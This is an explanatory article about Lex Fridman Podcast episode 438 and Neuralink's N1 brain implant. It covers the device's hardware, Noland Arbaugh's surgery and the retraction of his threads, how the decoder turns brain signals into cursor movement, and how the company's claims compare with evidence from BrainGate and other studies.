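# Lex Fridman Podcast 438: Elon Musk, the Neuralink team and Noland Arbaugh on brain implants and AI

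## The episode, its speakers and the device they discuss

*Elon Musk: Neuralink and the Future of Humanity*, released on 2 August 2024, is episode 438 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews by the computer scientist Lex Fridman. It is about Neuralink, a company that makes an implanted brain–computer interface, a system that records brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer, or sends signals into the brain. An audiobook service lists the episode at 8 hours and 46 minutes, and it was the longest Fridman had made.

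Fridman interviews five people separately. The podcast's episode page introduces Elon Musk as chief executive of Neuralink (and of SpaceX, Tesla and xAI), DJ Seo as its president and chief operating officer, Matthew MacDougall as its head neurosurgeon and Bliss Chapman as the lead of its brain interface software. The fifth guest, Noland Arbaugh, was the first person to receive the company's implant. Seo's interview is the longest, at a little over two hours, and contains most of the episode's information about the hardware.

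The interviews are separate, so the speakers don't correct one another. They also seem to have been recorded in different weeks. Musk opens by reporting that a second person has just received an implant, while MacDougall, recalling the first operation, is still "looking forward to number two". Human transcribers produced the podcast's transcript, which carries a warning that it may contain errors. Its timestamps run several minutes behind the audio's.

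Neuralink was at a very early stage. Arbaugh had his operation in January 2024. Musk said only that the second implant was going well, with "on the order of 400 electrodes" giving signals. He said he hoped for ten participants by the end of the year if regulators agreed. When the company registered its trial that May, Quartz reported an estimated enrolment of three.

The trial, called PRIME, is an early feasibility study, a small first test that precedes any attempt to prove that a device works well enough to sell. CenterWatch's registry entry gives its purpose as evaluating "initial clinical safety and device functionality". Syfrah, a site that republishes registry data, lists only adverse events from the device or the procedure as outcomes, counted over 12 months and then for up to 72 months. The listed outcomes do not include speed of cursor control, although Musk, Seo and MacDougall all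 mention the records Arbaugh had set. Musk's long-term aim, a faster link between people and AI, is even further from what the trial measures.

### What there is to record

A resting neuron maintains a voltage difference between its inside and outside. When enough stimulation reaches it, channels in its membrane open, charged particles flow through, and the voltage changes sharply, then recovers. This pulse, called a spike, lasts about a millisecond, and neurons use it to signal to one another. An electrode close to the cell can detect the small voltage change the spike causes in the surrounding fluid.

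Voluntary movement depends on spikes in the motor cortex, a strip of the brain's surface that runs down from the top of the head. A spinal cord injury interrupts the path from the motor cortex to the muscles but need not damage the cortex itself. Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues (2023) note in *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* that for many people with paralysis, the parts of the cortex that control movement are intact but disconnected from the muscles. Neuralink relies on this when it plans an operation. A candidate lies in a scanner and imagines moving their fingers, and the scan shows activity in the "hand knob", an omega-shaped fold in the middle of the strip, even though the fingers stay still. Neuralink then places the implant's threads in that area.

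A computer can use neural activity to work out where to move a cursor because many motor neurons have a preferred direction. A given neuron might fire fastest when the person intends to move up and to the left, and more slowly the further the intended movement turns away from that direction. A middling rate from one neuron is ambiguous, because the intended movement could be to either side of its preferred direction. Combining the rates of a few dozen neurons with different preferred directions largely removes this ambiguity. A decoder, the model that estimates the intended movement from the signals, learns how to combine them.

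How close the electrode has to be depends on what one wants to know. Seo compares recording from the brain to listening to a football game. Someone outside the stadium can tell from the cheering whether the home team is doing well, but learning the score or the next play requires a microphone inside, next to the huddle. Electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) are like the listener outside. They pick up the slow waves that arise when large numbers of neurons act together, but they cannot isolate one cell. Seo adds that one can still do an "incredible amount of stuff" with them, as with electrodes that rest on the brain's surface.

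Seo and Chapman both put the limit for that at roughly 100 microns, about the width of a human hair. Seo adds that a cube of brain tissue 100 microns on a side holds around 40 neurons, and takes 40 as the most that one electrode could record. The two numbers do not quite fit, because a sphere with a radius of 100 microns has about four times the volume of that cube and would hold some 170 neurons. This makes little practical difference, since an electrode picks up two or three at most. Most neurons are silent most of the time, and Seo does not explain what the others are doing.

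The field is much older than Neuralink. In 1969 Eberhard Fetz, at the University of Washington, gave monkeys food pellets for making a single neuron in the motor cortex fire faster, usually with sound or a visual display as feedback. After several sessions they could raise its rate by 50 to 500 per cent. Seo regards this experiment as the first closed-loop brain–computer interface. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos described neurons' preferred directions of movement. The Utah array is a small block of silicon needles for recording inside the cortex. Seo dates it to 1997, but *Neural Interfaces for Intracortical Recording*, a review, puts its first appearance in the early 1990s.

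Human trials of the array for controlling computers began in 2004 under the name BrainGate. The first two participants were men aged 25 and 55 who had injured the upper spinal cord three and five years earlier. According to *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, they could still control the signals in their motor cortex well enough to open e-mail and operate a television with a cursor. *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys* reports that 48 people had received Utah arrays by September 2018, 18 of whom had them for more than 30 days. Arbaugh was the first person to receive Neuralink's device but far from the first to have electrodes in the brain, as Seo acknowledges when he says "we're not the first ones".

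### From thread to Bluetooth

Neuralink's device, the N1 implant, is about as wide as a US quarter and nine millimetres thick, and it plugs the hole that the surgeon cuts in the skull. A rechargeable battery takes up most of its volume. Sixty-four flexible wires, called threads, hang below the implant. Each thread is 16 to 84 microns wide and less than 5 microns thick, and carries 16 electrodes, for a total of 1,024. The electrodes sit 200 microns apart, so a row of 16 covers three millimetres and records at many depths in the cortex at once.

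Each electrode measures voltage, and it has to do so often. A spike is over in a millisecond, and to recognise its shape, Chapman explains, one needs many measurements within that millisecond. The N1 takes just under 20,000 a second, or about 20 per spike. It stores each as a 10-bit number, which allows 1,024 voltage levels (that this equals the number of electrodes is a coincidence). The total is simple multiplication:

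1,024 electrodes × 20,000 samples per second × 10 bits ≈ 205 million bits per second

Seo rounds this to 200 megabits. This is the rate of raw voltage data, most of which is noise. The speakers also use bits per second for how fast Arbaugh could communicate, but that is a separate measure, and their figures for it are in single digits.

Seo says radio links that could carry 200 megabits exist, but a transmitter handling that much data would warm the surrounding tissue, and the implant has to work in a "very, very thermally-constrained environment". When discussing charging, Seo mentions strict rules against warming the tissue by two degrees Celsius. The N1 therefore does its first round of analysis inside the skull. A custom chip amplifies and digitises the signal, then looks for the characteristic dip and rise of a spike. For each candidate, it calculates the heights and timings of three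 humps in the waveform and uses these six values to estimate whether the event was a spike.

Chapman says the implant reduces each electrode's signal to a one or a zero every millisecond, indicating whether there was a spike. For 1,024 electrodes, this produces about one megabit per second, a two-hundredth of the original data rate, and it will compress further because most entries are zeros. The implant sends the data over Bluetooth, in batches of 15 milliseconds, to a phone or computer that runs the decoder. Seo says Bluetooth transmission is the largest source of delay in the system and does not expect to use it permanently. The company chose Bluetooth because nearly every device already has it.

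The chip discards 99.5 per cent of the data. Chapman justifies this by saying that the decoder needs only the frequency of spikes. That justification held up less well after threads retracted from Arbaugh's brain, and Neuralink then changed what the chip sends.

### Flexible threads and the Utah array

Seo and MacDougall both explain the N1 by contrast with the Utah array, which most earlier high-performing interfaces used.

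| | N1 implant | Utah array |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 1,024, on 64 threads | Usually 96, one at the tip of each needle |
| Depth of recording | Many depths, over about 3 mm | One depth, typically 1 to 1.5 mm |
| Material | Flexible polymer and metal | Rigid silicon |
| Insertion | Robot, one thread at a time | Pneumatic inserter, all needles at once |
| Electronics | Chip, battery and radio under the scalp | None; wires lead to a port through the skin |

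The easiest difference to understand is the port, which Seo calls one of the biggest failure modes for infection. The record is better than that suggests. Rubin and colleagues followed 14 BrainGate participants from 2004 to 2021, for more than 17,000 array-days, and found no infection inside the skull and one local skin infection, which cleared up with oral antibiotics. Irritated skin around the port or the incision was common, and made up about half of the 68 adverse events they attributed to the device. A wireless implant under a closed scalp needs no port, and no cable or transmitter on top of the head.

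MacDougall says Utah arrays "would fail routinely" because hammering their rigid spikes into the brain provokes an immune response, scar tissue encloses the spikes, and the signal fades. He trained partly at the California Institute of Technology, in a laboratory that put the arrays into macaques, and recalls a project there to limit scar tissue with chemotherapy. Seo adds that the insertion kills nearby neurons and that the scar then pushes the surviving ones out of range.

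Woeppel, Hughes and colleagues (2021) found support for the mechanism in *Explant Analysis of Utah Electrode Arrays Implanted in Human Cortex for Brain-Computer-Interfaces*, where they examined six arrays that surgeons had removed from two people. Tissue had grown more thickly over the two arrays implanted for 987 days than over the four implanted for 182. But those two also had more damage to their metal and insulation, which could also have weakened their signals. *Finite element model predicts micromotion-induced strain profiles* gives some support to the case for flexibility. It simulates a stiff array shifting against soft tissue, and electrodes in human motor cortex tended to have weaker signals where the model predicted more strain.

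The claim that the arrays "fail routinely" is harder to support. In *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants*, Hahn, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,319 recording sessions from 20 Utah arrays implanted in people, some for more than seven years. On average, 41 per cent of electrodes detected spikes in the first three months of recording and 34 per cent in the last three. Of the 14 arrays whose signals they could test for intended movement, 11 remained useful throughout. Three arrays failed, losing much of their signal within a year, one of them after a blow to the port. The typical array declined slowly, but arrays varied widely, and Hahn and colleagues could not fully explain why.

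MacDougall's impression may come from the animals he worked with. Hahn and colleagues found that more than half of the arrays in people still had spikes on a fifth of their electrodes after three years, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in an earlier study of monkeys. An array can still be useful after its signal has weakened badly. The participant in *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) had had his arrays for over five years, and their signal-to-noise ratio had dropped to about a third of its first-year value.

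Seo's evidence for the threads is much weaker. It consists of the company's own stained images of brain tissue from an animal, seven months after implantation, in which neurons touch the threads and no collagen shows around them. Seo concludes that insertion caused "basically zero trauma". A few minutes later, at 2:59 in the transcript, Seo says that scar tissue does form in the months after surgery and probably now holds the threads in place in Arbaugh's brain. The two statements can both be true, because Seo blames the scar on the removal of the dura, the tough membrane over the brain, so scarring may occur at the surface while the deeper tissue stays free of it. But that would mean the design moves the scarring somewhere less harmful, which is a weaker claim than avoiding it.

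Seo is more cautious than MacDougall about how long the threads will last, and says that the question "still needs to be answered". Two years later, *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, described the long-term reliability of electrodes inside the cortex as uncertain. The review includes the N1 in this class.

The N1's clearest advantage in August 2024 was its number of electrodes. Musk's figure of 400 working electrodes in the second participant is 39 per cent of the N1's 1,024. That is almost the same share as a Utah array manages in its first months, if "providing signals" means roughly what Hahn and colleagues mean by detecting spikes, but 39 per cent of a Utah array is fewer than 40 electrodes. Hahn and colleagues found that the accuracy of the movement signal grows only with the logarithm of the number of electrodes. Each doubling adds about the same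 amount, so ten times as many electrodes give less than ten times the control. Extrapolating to 1,024 electrodes, they projected that their best arrays would reach at least 70 per cent of the accuracy of an able-bodied person using a mouse, and that the poorest would remain far below that level.

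## The operation of January 2024 and Arbaugh's first months with the implant

Noland Arbaugh, aged 29, received Neuralink's N1 implant on 28 January 2024 at the Barrow Neurological Institute in Phoenix, Arizona. Neuralink had previously performed the operation only on animals, and the number of electrodes that would work in a person depended on it. Arbaugh had been paralysed from the shoulders down since 2016, when something struck his head as he dived into a lake. Before the operation, he used a tablet by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. According to New Mobility's *Noland Arbaugh’s Life as the First Neuralink Recipient*, he spent most of his time in bed watching television and relied on his parents and brother because the state provided only limited hours of care.

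On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Arbaugh is cheerful about those years. He says that being a quadriplegic "isn't that bad" and that he was never depressed for long. *The Merge*, Ashlee Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, describes eight years of complacency at best and depression at worst. "I just draw in resources," Arbaugh told Vance, "and give nothing out."

A half-drunk friend phoned Arbaugh around noon one day to say that Neuralink had opened a trial. Arbaugh had never heard of the company. He applied through its patient registry, and staff checked his medical records, interviewed him and visited his home, since participants use the N1 at home rather than in a laboratory. MacDougall says the trial has excluded people because their skull or scalp was too thick or too thin.

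Once selected, Arbaugh considered letting someone else go first, because the first implant in a person might be "the worst version ever" and he assumed the company would let him go second or third. But he liked the idea of being first at something, and he believed God had been preparing him for it. He hesitated over the surgery because his brain was "all I have left". The only worry he mentioned to Vance was what a bad outcome would do to his mother.

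### Rehearsal and surgery

The team had done hundreds of animal operations, by MacDougall's count. Before the first human operation, it also practised on a replica of Arbaugh. Engineers printed his skull from scans, reproduced his face and scalp, and filled the skull with a soft polymer brain that included copies of his blood vessels and pulsed like a living one. They adjusted the polymer mix until a needle entered it much as it would enter real tissue. The team put the head on a mannequin's body, wheeled it into a CT scanner, identified it aloud by number and operated on it in a mock operating theatre. The pulse made the rehearsal harder because the robot has to reach a precise depth below a surface that keeps moving.

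The real operation began at seven in the morning. With Arbaugh under anaesthetic, a CT scan confirmed that the planned hole lay over the hand area, which functional MRI had located beforehand. MacDougall folded back a flap of skin, removed a disc of skull one inch across and opened the dura beneath it. Seo says this stage typically ends an hour to an hour and a half into an operation.

MacDougall then left the sterile area and sat down at the robot's software. He used a lasso tool to outline the patches of cortex he wanted, and the program filled them with insertion targets that avoided the visible blood vessels. He explains that he made the selection himself because a doctor has to be in charge of every medical decision.

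Each thread ends in a tiny loop. The robot shines violet light on the loop, which makes the polymer glow so that the cameras can find it. A needle 10 to 12 microns wide at the tip, slightly wider than a red blood cell, hooks the loop, peels the thread off its backing, pushes it into the cortex and withdraws, leaving the thread in place. The robot inserts one thread at a time, and the team checks whether each has gone in and how deep. Inserting Arbaugh's threads took about 30 minutes, or less than half a minute per thread. The robot is built around a granite slab and weighs about a ton, because vibration would spoil its aim. The team had brought some 40 needles in case any broke, and used one.

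MacDougall resumed work to close the opening. The surgeon lays a substitute for the dura over the brain, fits the implant into the hole, screws it to the skull and sews the skin over it. The whole operation took about three and a half hours.

Seo describes the robot as automatic or semi-automatic and would like it to do the surgery at a single click one day. MacDougall is more reserved about its current abilities. He recalls an operation to move a blood vessel off a facial nerve, in which the surgeons found an aneurysm that the scans had not clearly shown and changed their plan on the spot. Neuralink's robot carries out a fixed plan, which a person can interrupt but the robot cannot revise.

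### The evidence on safety

When Fridman asks how anyone knows the procedure is safe, Seo answers that the gold standard is to look at the tissue. Neuralink's pathologists examine slices of brain from implanted animals, some killed within three months of surgery and others later. The seven-month images show almost no trauma, which Seo attributes to the threads' size and flexibility and to the robot avoiding blood vessels. The images make his explanation plausible, but the company chose them, and Seo does not say how many animals or insertion sites looked as good.

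Some animals fared worse. Reuters, in *Exclusive-Musk's Neuralink has faced issues with its tiny wires for years* (2024), reported that some implanted pigs developed granulomas, inflammation that can surround a foreign object. One pig had a fever and was heaving after surgery, but the researchers did not realise how ill it had been until they examined its brain after death. A months-long investigation did not find the cause, but one source said the company still concluded that the device and threads were not to blame. The company may have had grounds for this, for instance if pigs without threads had also fallen ill, but Reuters reports none.

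MacDougall compares the risk of bleeding with that of a routine treatment in which surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain. They pass a rigid wire through tissue they cannot see, and about one patient in 100 has a bleed. He says Neuralink wants to be "maybe two or three orders of magnitude safer than that", or one bleed in 10,000 to 100,000 patients. The N1's threads go only a few millimetres deep, and cameras show the vessels on the surface, so there is good reason to expect a lower risk. But MacDougall's figure is a target, and he gives no measured rate.

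Arbaugh's operation alone could not establish the N1's bleed rate. Even if the N1 were as risky as a deep electrode, 99 operations in 100 would pass without a bleed. After *n* operations with no bleed, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show a rate under one in 10,000, Neuralink would need about 30,000 operations without a bleed. It had reported about 30 participants by November 2026, and that many operations could at best show a rate under one in ten.

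A single case could show that the robot could place threads in a living human cortex and that the patient could use the signals. It could also expose a fault, as Arbaugh's soon did. Measuring how well the implant works and how often it causes harm requires a larger, pivotal trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Neuralink's first pivotal trial in November 2026, according to the company's announcement. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the announcement did not give the number of participants.

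The safety case also covers removal, and the method depends on how long the implant has been in place. Seo says that for about three months after surgery the threads pull out easily. Later, scar tissue holds them in place, so the surgeon cuts them, leaves them and their electrodes in the brain, unscrews the implant and closes the hole with a new implant or a plastic cap. Seo thinks the cut threads can stay there permanently, because they did not migrate in the company's animal studies. Most of the company's monkeys have already had an old implant replaced with a newer one.

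### From a moving finger to a moving cursor

When Arbaugh first saw his mother after the operation, he pretended not to know who she was. He had planned this as a prank, and he stopped when she began to cry.

The team switched on the implant within about an hour of surgery. Staff showed Arbaugh a tablet with live signals from eight channels, and he tried to move his fingers one after another. Each time he tried to move his index finger, a yellow spike appeared. Seo remembers him clenching a fist. The people around him applauded, which he found "super unnecessary", since the device was doing what it was meant to do.

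After the accident, hospital staff told Arbaugh to keep trying to move in case some connections recovered, and he did so for years, sometimes for eight hours at a stretch. He believes this practice made training the decoder easier. If so, other participants may not learn as quickly as he did.

Within a week or two Arbaugh could move a cursor by attempted movement. When he tried to push his hand to the right, the cursor went right, though his hand stayed still. The team also asked him to imagine moving without trying to, which at first made little sense to him. One day, while playing Webgrid, Neuralink's test of cursor control, he looked ahead to the next square and the cursor "just shot over" before he had tried to move. It was the first time he felt he was controlling it with his mind, and he smiled for the rest of the day.

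The effect Fridman calls digital telepathy may have a more ordinary explanation. Arbaugh had already noticed, watching his signals on a screen, that spikes appeared slightly before he felt himself attempt a movement. Chapman, who joins this part of the interview, says the motor cortex can represent both attempted and imagined movement. The decoder may therefore have been picking up the preparation for a movement. Arbaugh now mixes attempted and imagined movement, and his experience fits this explanation, because imagined movement works for him only after the decoder has trained for a while on attempted movement.

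### The threads withdraw

About four weeks after the operation, Arbaugh's control began to deteriorate, and Seo thinks Arbaugh himself was the first to notice. The team was trying different algorithms and screen designs at the time, so it expected his results to vary, but they declined steadily. Changes in impedance and in the rate of spikes on each channel suggested that the threads were the problem. Impedance is the electrical opposition between an electrode and its surroundings, and it can change sharply if the electrode leaves the tissue. Because every thread has electrodes at many depths, the team could also see from the pattern of changes that the threads were sliding out.

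Musk says at 3:18 in the transcript that only "10, 15%" of Arbaugh's electrodes were working, which would be about 100 to 150. Arbaugh gave The Wall Street Journal a matching estimate, reported in Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. If 85 per cent of the 64 threads had come out, about ten remained, with 160 electrodes in total. Neither figure shows how many working electrodes he lost through the retraction, and Musk does not say how many worked at the start. Only about 400 of the second participant's electrodes gave signals, although Neuralink reported no retraction in that case, so an electrode can evidently be in place and give no signal.

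Seo's explanation, at 2:42 in the transcript, is that a human brain is ten times the size of a monkey's or a sheep's and moved "a lot more than we expected" in Arbaugh's surgery. Arbaugh said it moved up to three times as much as the company had expected. The upper end of each thread is attached to an implant screwed to the skull, but only soft tissue holds the lower end, so the thread can pull out of the tissue when the brain shifts away from the skull. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’* reports that people familiar with the company suspected another cause, air that had become trapped in the skull after surgery.

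MacDougall's account of the same operation is hard to reconcile with this. He says the team had worried that the brain might move unexpectedly or sag away from the skull. "Fortunately everything went well," he says, calling it "one of the smoothest outcomes we could have imagined". That may be true of the day itself, since the threads went in and the patient woke up well. But it is too generous as a judgement on the operation, because most of the threads were out of place within weeks and the surgeons changed their technique before the next patient.

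Five people familiar with the subject told Reuters in May 2024 that Neuralink had known about the problem of thread retraction for years. Three of them said that animal tests had shown the threads might retract, and that Neuralink judged the risk too low to justify a redesign. One said the company had given the FDA those results when it applied to begin human trials. The agency would not comment on whether it knew, and Neuralink did not respond to Reuters. The sources were anonymous, but their account is compatible with Seo's, because the company could have seen retraction in animals and still underestimated how far a human brain would move. However, it undercuts Seo's presentation of the retraction as the kind of failure that clinical trials exist to uncover. Fridman does not raise the report with Seo, although it appeared eleven weeks before the episode.

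Two of Reuters' sources said that redesigning the threads to anchor them could lead to tissue damage if the threads came loose or a surgeon had to remove them. Neuralink had designed the threads to come out cleanly so that it could replace the implant later, but this may also have made them more likely to come loose. Robert Gaunt, a neural engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, told Reuters that movement so soon after surgery was disappointing but not unforeseen.

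On 12 April, weeks after the decline began, the Barrow Neurological Institute's *PRIME Study Site Announcement* (2024) described a "successful procedure". Neuralink did not disclose the retraction until May, apparently only after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it. Its blog post did not give the number of threads affected.

For the second participant, known as Alex, the surgeons reduced the brain's motion during the operation and narrowed the gap between the implant and the brain. MacDougall had said that surgeons could narrow the gap by sculpting the skull so that the implant sat lower and put less tension on the threads. In August 2024, Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* reported no retraction in Alex and said that Arbaugh's threads had stabilised. This was encouraging, but only weeks had passed since Alex's operation. It is not publicly known whether threads have retracted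 in anyone since. Neuralink has submitted a paper with safety data to the New England Journal of Medicine, according to PYMNTS (2025), and it may answer the question for the first three patients.

The operation has since changed more fundamentally. In the episode, Seo describes a plan to insert the threads through the dura without removing it, in the hope of causing less scarring and making the threads easier to extract. This was difficult because the membrane is thick enough to break a needle and hides the blood vessels from an ordinary camera. Seo does not explain what would hold the threads still if there were less scar tissue around them. Surgeons at Toronto Western Hospital performed the first operation of this kind in May 2026, according to Road to VR's *Elon Musk’s Brain-chip Startup Aims for Scalability with New Transdural Procedure*.

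### Losing the implant's use, and living with it

Neuralink told Arbaugh about the retraction just before he set off for a tour of its site in Fremont, California. At first he wanted the surgeons to replace the implant, the next day if necessary. Protothema's *First human brain implant malfunctioned, Neuralink says* (2024) reports that Neuralink discussed removing it, but Arbaugh later said the company wanted to avoid more surgery. He had used the device for about a month and did not know whether it would ever work again. After a few low days he decided to keep doing the daily data collection for the sake of later participants, even if he never moved a cursor again.

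A change in what the implant measured restored his control within weeks, and he later beat his earlier speed record. Seo describes his performance as "better than before", which is true of speed, but Arbaugh could no longer make left and right clicks by trying to move a finger, as he had before the retraction. Instead, the cursor clicked on whatever it rested on for 0.3 seconds, so he had to keep it moving when he did not want to click. He lost several games of chess to accidental clicks. One night, when he was not using the implant, he caught himself making the same circling motion as he tried to fall asleep.

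When Fridman asks what he would improve, Arbaugh first mentions clicking on demand. He also wants to connect the implant to his phone and to game consoles, adjust more of the cursor's settings himself, and type by attempting the hand shapes of the sign-language alphabet. At the time, he had to enter text by dictating or by picking letters on a virtual keyboard.

Arbaugh most values needing other people less. Before the implant, he needed someone to sit him up with his iPad at night and stay awake until he finished using it. With the implant, he could play the strategy game Civilization VI by himself until morning, though the battery limited how long he could play without a break. Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip* describes him interrupting games to recharge the implant with a hat that has a charger in it.

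Arbaugh has kept using the implant. In September 2025 he told Fortune (2025) that he could not feel it. Business Today's *'I have potential again'* (2025) reported that he was using it to study, play games and control devices. Trend Hunter's *Surgically-Implanted Brain Computers*, a less careful source that gets the month of his operation wrong, reports that he used it for up to ten hours a day, was taking neuroscience courses and had started a business as a public speaker. In February 2026 he spoke about his experience with the implant at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. These accounts rely on Arbaugh's own word, and he now has a professional interest in the story, but they agree with one another and with what he told Fridman in 2024.

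Arbaugh still relies on other people for his physical care. The photographs with Vance's article show him at home in Yuma, Arizona, hanging in a sling as a woman helps lift him from his bed, and being fed at the dinner table. He told Fridman that he needs someone physically there for 99 per cent of the things he cannot do himself, which is why he hopes to control a robot one day.

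## How the software turned brain signals into cursor movement

Arbaugh could play Civilization VI alone until morning because an app on his laptop turned the implant's output into mouse commands. Chapman, whose team develops the app, told Lex Fridman that the computer receives the same messages an ordinary mouse would send, so Arbaugh could use the programs he already had. Neuralink sometimes updated the app four or five times a day, and one day of research could involve hundreds of different decoders.

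### From a spike to the screen

When Arbaugh wants the cursor to go right, some neurons near his electrodes fire faster and others fire more slowly. The implant detects their spikes and sends them over Bluetooth in 15-millisecond windows. Even a neuron firing 100 times a second produces only one or two spikes per window, so the decoder has to combine signals from many electrodes. Arbaugh's decoder is a deep neural network that outputs a velocity, meaning a direction and a speed. The app moves the cursor at that velocity, then repeats the process with the next window.

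Small errors in a velocity decoder's estimates do little harm. If one estimate points a little too high and the next a little too low, the errors roughly cancel, and the user can steer to correct what remains. Arbaugh could also adjust how fast the cursor responded, how much the app smoothed its path and how easily it stopped.

Steering the cursor depends on seeing errors promptly. A user who sees the cursor veer off pushes it back and watches for the result. If it appears late, the user pushes for too long and overshoots. Paradromics, a company with a rival implant, demonstrates this with a Super Mario game that becomes clumsy to play with a delay of 200 milliseconds and unplayable at 500.

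Chapman puts Neuralink's delay, from spike to cursor movement, at about 22 milliseconds (5:28 in the transcript). A command from the motor cortex takes about 75 milliseconds to affect the hand, and a good gaming mouse adds about five more. When Chapman joined the company about three years earlier, the radio updated only every 30 to 50 milliseconds, so the cursor was choppy no matter how good the decoder was. The remaining delay is hard to cut because Bluetooth's low-energy protocol allows an update every 7.5 milliseconds at best, and a screen that refreshes 120 times a second takes 8.3 milliseconds to show a new image.

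Chapman thinks it is quite possible that people with paralysis will dominate most e-sports competitions within five to ten years, because they will have the best technology and the time to play. He also thinks they will benefit from sending commands that do not have to pass through muscle. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* offers some outside support for this speed advantage. It found that its participant, clicking through a brain–computer interface in a simple reaction test, was significantly faster than 12 of 20 able-bodied people, though significantly less accurate than seven of them. But most games require more than reacting, and Chapman concedes that the motor cortex can plan a sequence of actions in advance, which would reduce the benefit. The implant's lead over a hand and mouse is about 58 milliseconds. Arbaugh was taking over a second to select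 each target in Webgrid, so by 2024 something other than delay was limiting his speed.

### Learning from a user who cannot move

A decoder learns from examples of brain signals labeled with the intended movements, and Chapman thinks the main difficulty was getting those labels right. A mouse would record Arbaugh's movements if he could use one, but his hand stays still, and nobody can see what he is trying to do at a given moment. Neuralink has to tell him what to attempt and then assume that he attempted it.

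The team began with what it calls body mapping. An animated hand on the screen opened, closed or moved a finger, Arbaugh imagined doing the same, and the software checked which imagined movements changed the signal. His electrodes distinguished the thumb, index finger and little finger of his right hand well, but could barely tell his left ring finger from his left middle finger. Arbaugh then tried different ways of controlling the cursor, including wiggling his wrist, moving his whole arm and, at one point, using his feet. The best method had to feel natural to him and produce a signal the electrodes could pick up.

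The next step is calibration. In the open-loop version, Arbaugh doesn't control the cursor yet. He watches it cross the screen and imagines pushing it. The simplest label for his intended movement assumes that he matches the cursor's speed throughout, while another assumes that he pushes harder at the start and eases off towards the end. The team can also hide the cursor and ask him to move it exactly 200 pixels to the right, which assumes only that he gets the distance right. Chapman compares the task to matching a movement on a screen with an arm that is numb and shut in a box.

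Training data can easily be mislabelled. If the cursor starts moving and Arbaugh responds a fifth of a second late, about 13 windows of resting activity go into the dataset labelled "move right". The decoder is trained on good and bad labels alike, so it becomes a compromise between them. It may still be right on average, which is enough to get a cursor across a screen, but stopping it quickly on a small square requires labels that are right from moment to moment.

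In one animal experiment, Neuralink recorded brain signals from a monkey that was moving a real mouse, so the team knew the hand's exact path. A decoder trained to reproduce that path gave worse control than one trained on the assumption that the monkey wanted to go straight to the target. Chapman explains that it is better to predict the intention than the movement. If so, measuring the hand more accurately would not provide the right training labels, even for people who can move.

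Once a first decoder works, the user can control the cursor and the team can retrain the decoder on the results. This is called closed-loop calibration. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (2025) describes an example from another laboratory. Two participants with spinal cord injuries first watched a computer move a cursor while they attempted to move a thumb or finger, as if working a game controller. They then controlled the cursor themselves with computer assistance, which the researchers reduced after each block of trials as they updated the decoder.

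Chapman is wary of this second stage because the user adapts too. If the first decoder has a quirk, a skilled user finds a way around it, perhaps by imagining the hand at a certain angle. The next retraining then builds on that workaround, which the user may not remember the following morning. The cursor's path also does not reveal where the user meant to go, because a bad decoder can send the cursor somewhere else. Chapman prefers to improve open-loop calibration, mainly because it is easier to debug, but does not consider the problem solved.

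It is also hard to tell in advance whether a new decoder is better. Neuralink once compared a fully connected network with one that first ran a sliding filter over each electrode's signal. The filtered version predicted recorded data more accurately but was "far worse" when people used it to control a cursor. A person steering a cursor reacts to the decoder's mistakes, and old recordings don't include reactions to a new decoder's mistakes. Using more computing power to fit those recordings would therefore not have found the best decoder.

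Wrong clicks are harder to correct than wrong movements. A wrong click can close a tab or send a half-written message, and the decoder's next estimate can't undo it. People also tend to hold the cursor still when they click, so a decoder can mistake stillness for clicking. In Arbaugh's first week, his click signal collapsed whenever he moved the cursor and rose when he stopped, which made dragging impossible. Waiting several seconds to be sure of each click would prevent many errors, but it would make clicking very slow.

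### Why a good decoder goes bad

Even a well-trained decoder gets worse over time, because neurons' baseline firing rates change from day to day. The decoder relies on the difference between a neuron's resting rate and its rate during an intended movement. Chapman likens the problem to weighing rice in a pot whose weight changes every day. Arbaugh first notices the change as bias, when the cursor tends to creep in one direction while he is not trying to move it. He can correct the bias in a panel at the side of the screen, an idea Neuralink took from the BrainGate trials. He can also recalibrate without anyone's help, even at two in the morning.

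The obvious remedy is to measure the new baseline and subtract it. This worked very well in monkeys but poorly in Arbaugh, and Chapman does not know why. One guess is that Arbaugh may have been chatting or watching a podcast during the measurement, so his brain was in a different state from when he used the cursor. Canario, Shearer and colleagues (2026) found in *Motor cortex-based intracortical BCI performance is robust to changes in attentional load* that control held up when people did a second task at the same time, which gives some reason to doubt this explanation. But it could still be right, because a decoder can tolerate distraction during use and still perform worse when the baseline was measured in the wrong conditions.

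Daily recalibration is common elsewhere. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* describes four participants whose decoders the researchers recalibrated every day. Three of them then reached 92 to 99 per cent of their targets on average, in a task with only eight possible target positions.

### Recovering speed with fewer electrodes

Arbaugh's threads retracted, leaving him with about 15 per cent of his electrodes and exposing a weakness in how the implant compressed its data. The implant sent only the spikes it recognised, which left out the faint pulses of more distant neurons. The decoder could do without those pulses when most electrodes were in place, but they made up a much larger share of the available activity once so few electrodes remained.

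Spike-band power recovers some of it. The implant measures how strong the signal is in the frequency range where spikes occur, without checking whether each pulse is a spike. Signals from distant neurons add up to background noise that neuroscientists call hash, which grows when those neurons fire more. Nobody can tell which neuron is responsible, but the decoder can use the hash as long as it varies with the intended direction. The disadvantage is that a power reading takes more data to send than a one or a zero and needs a different method of compression.

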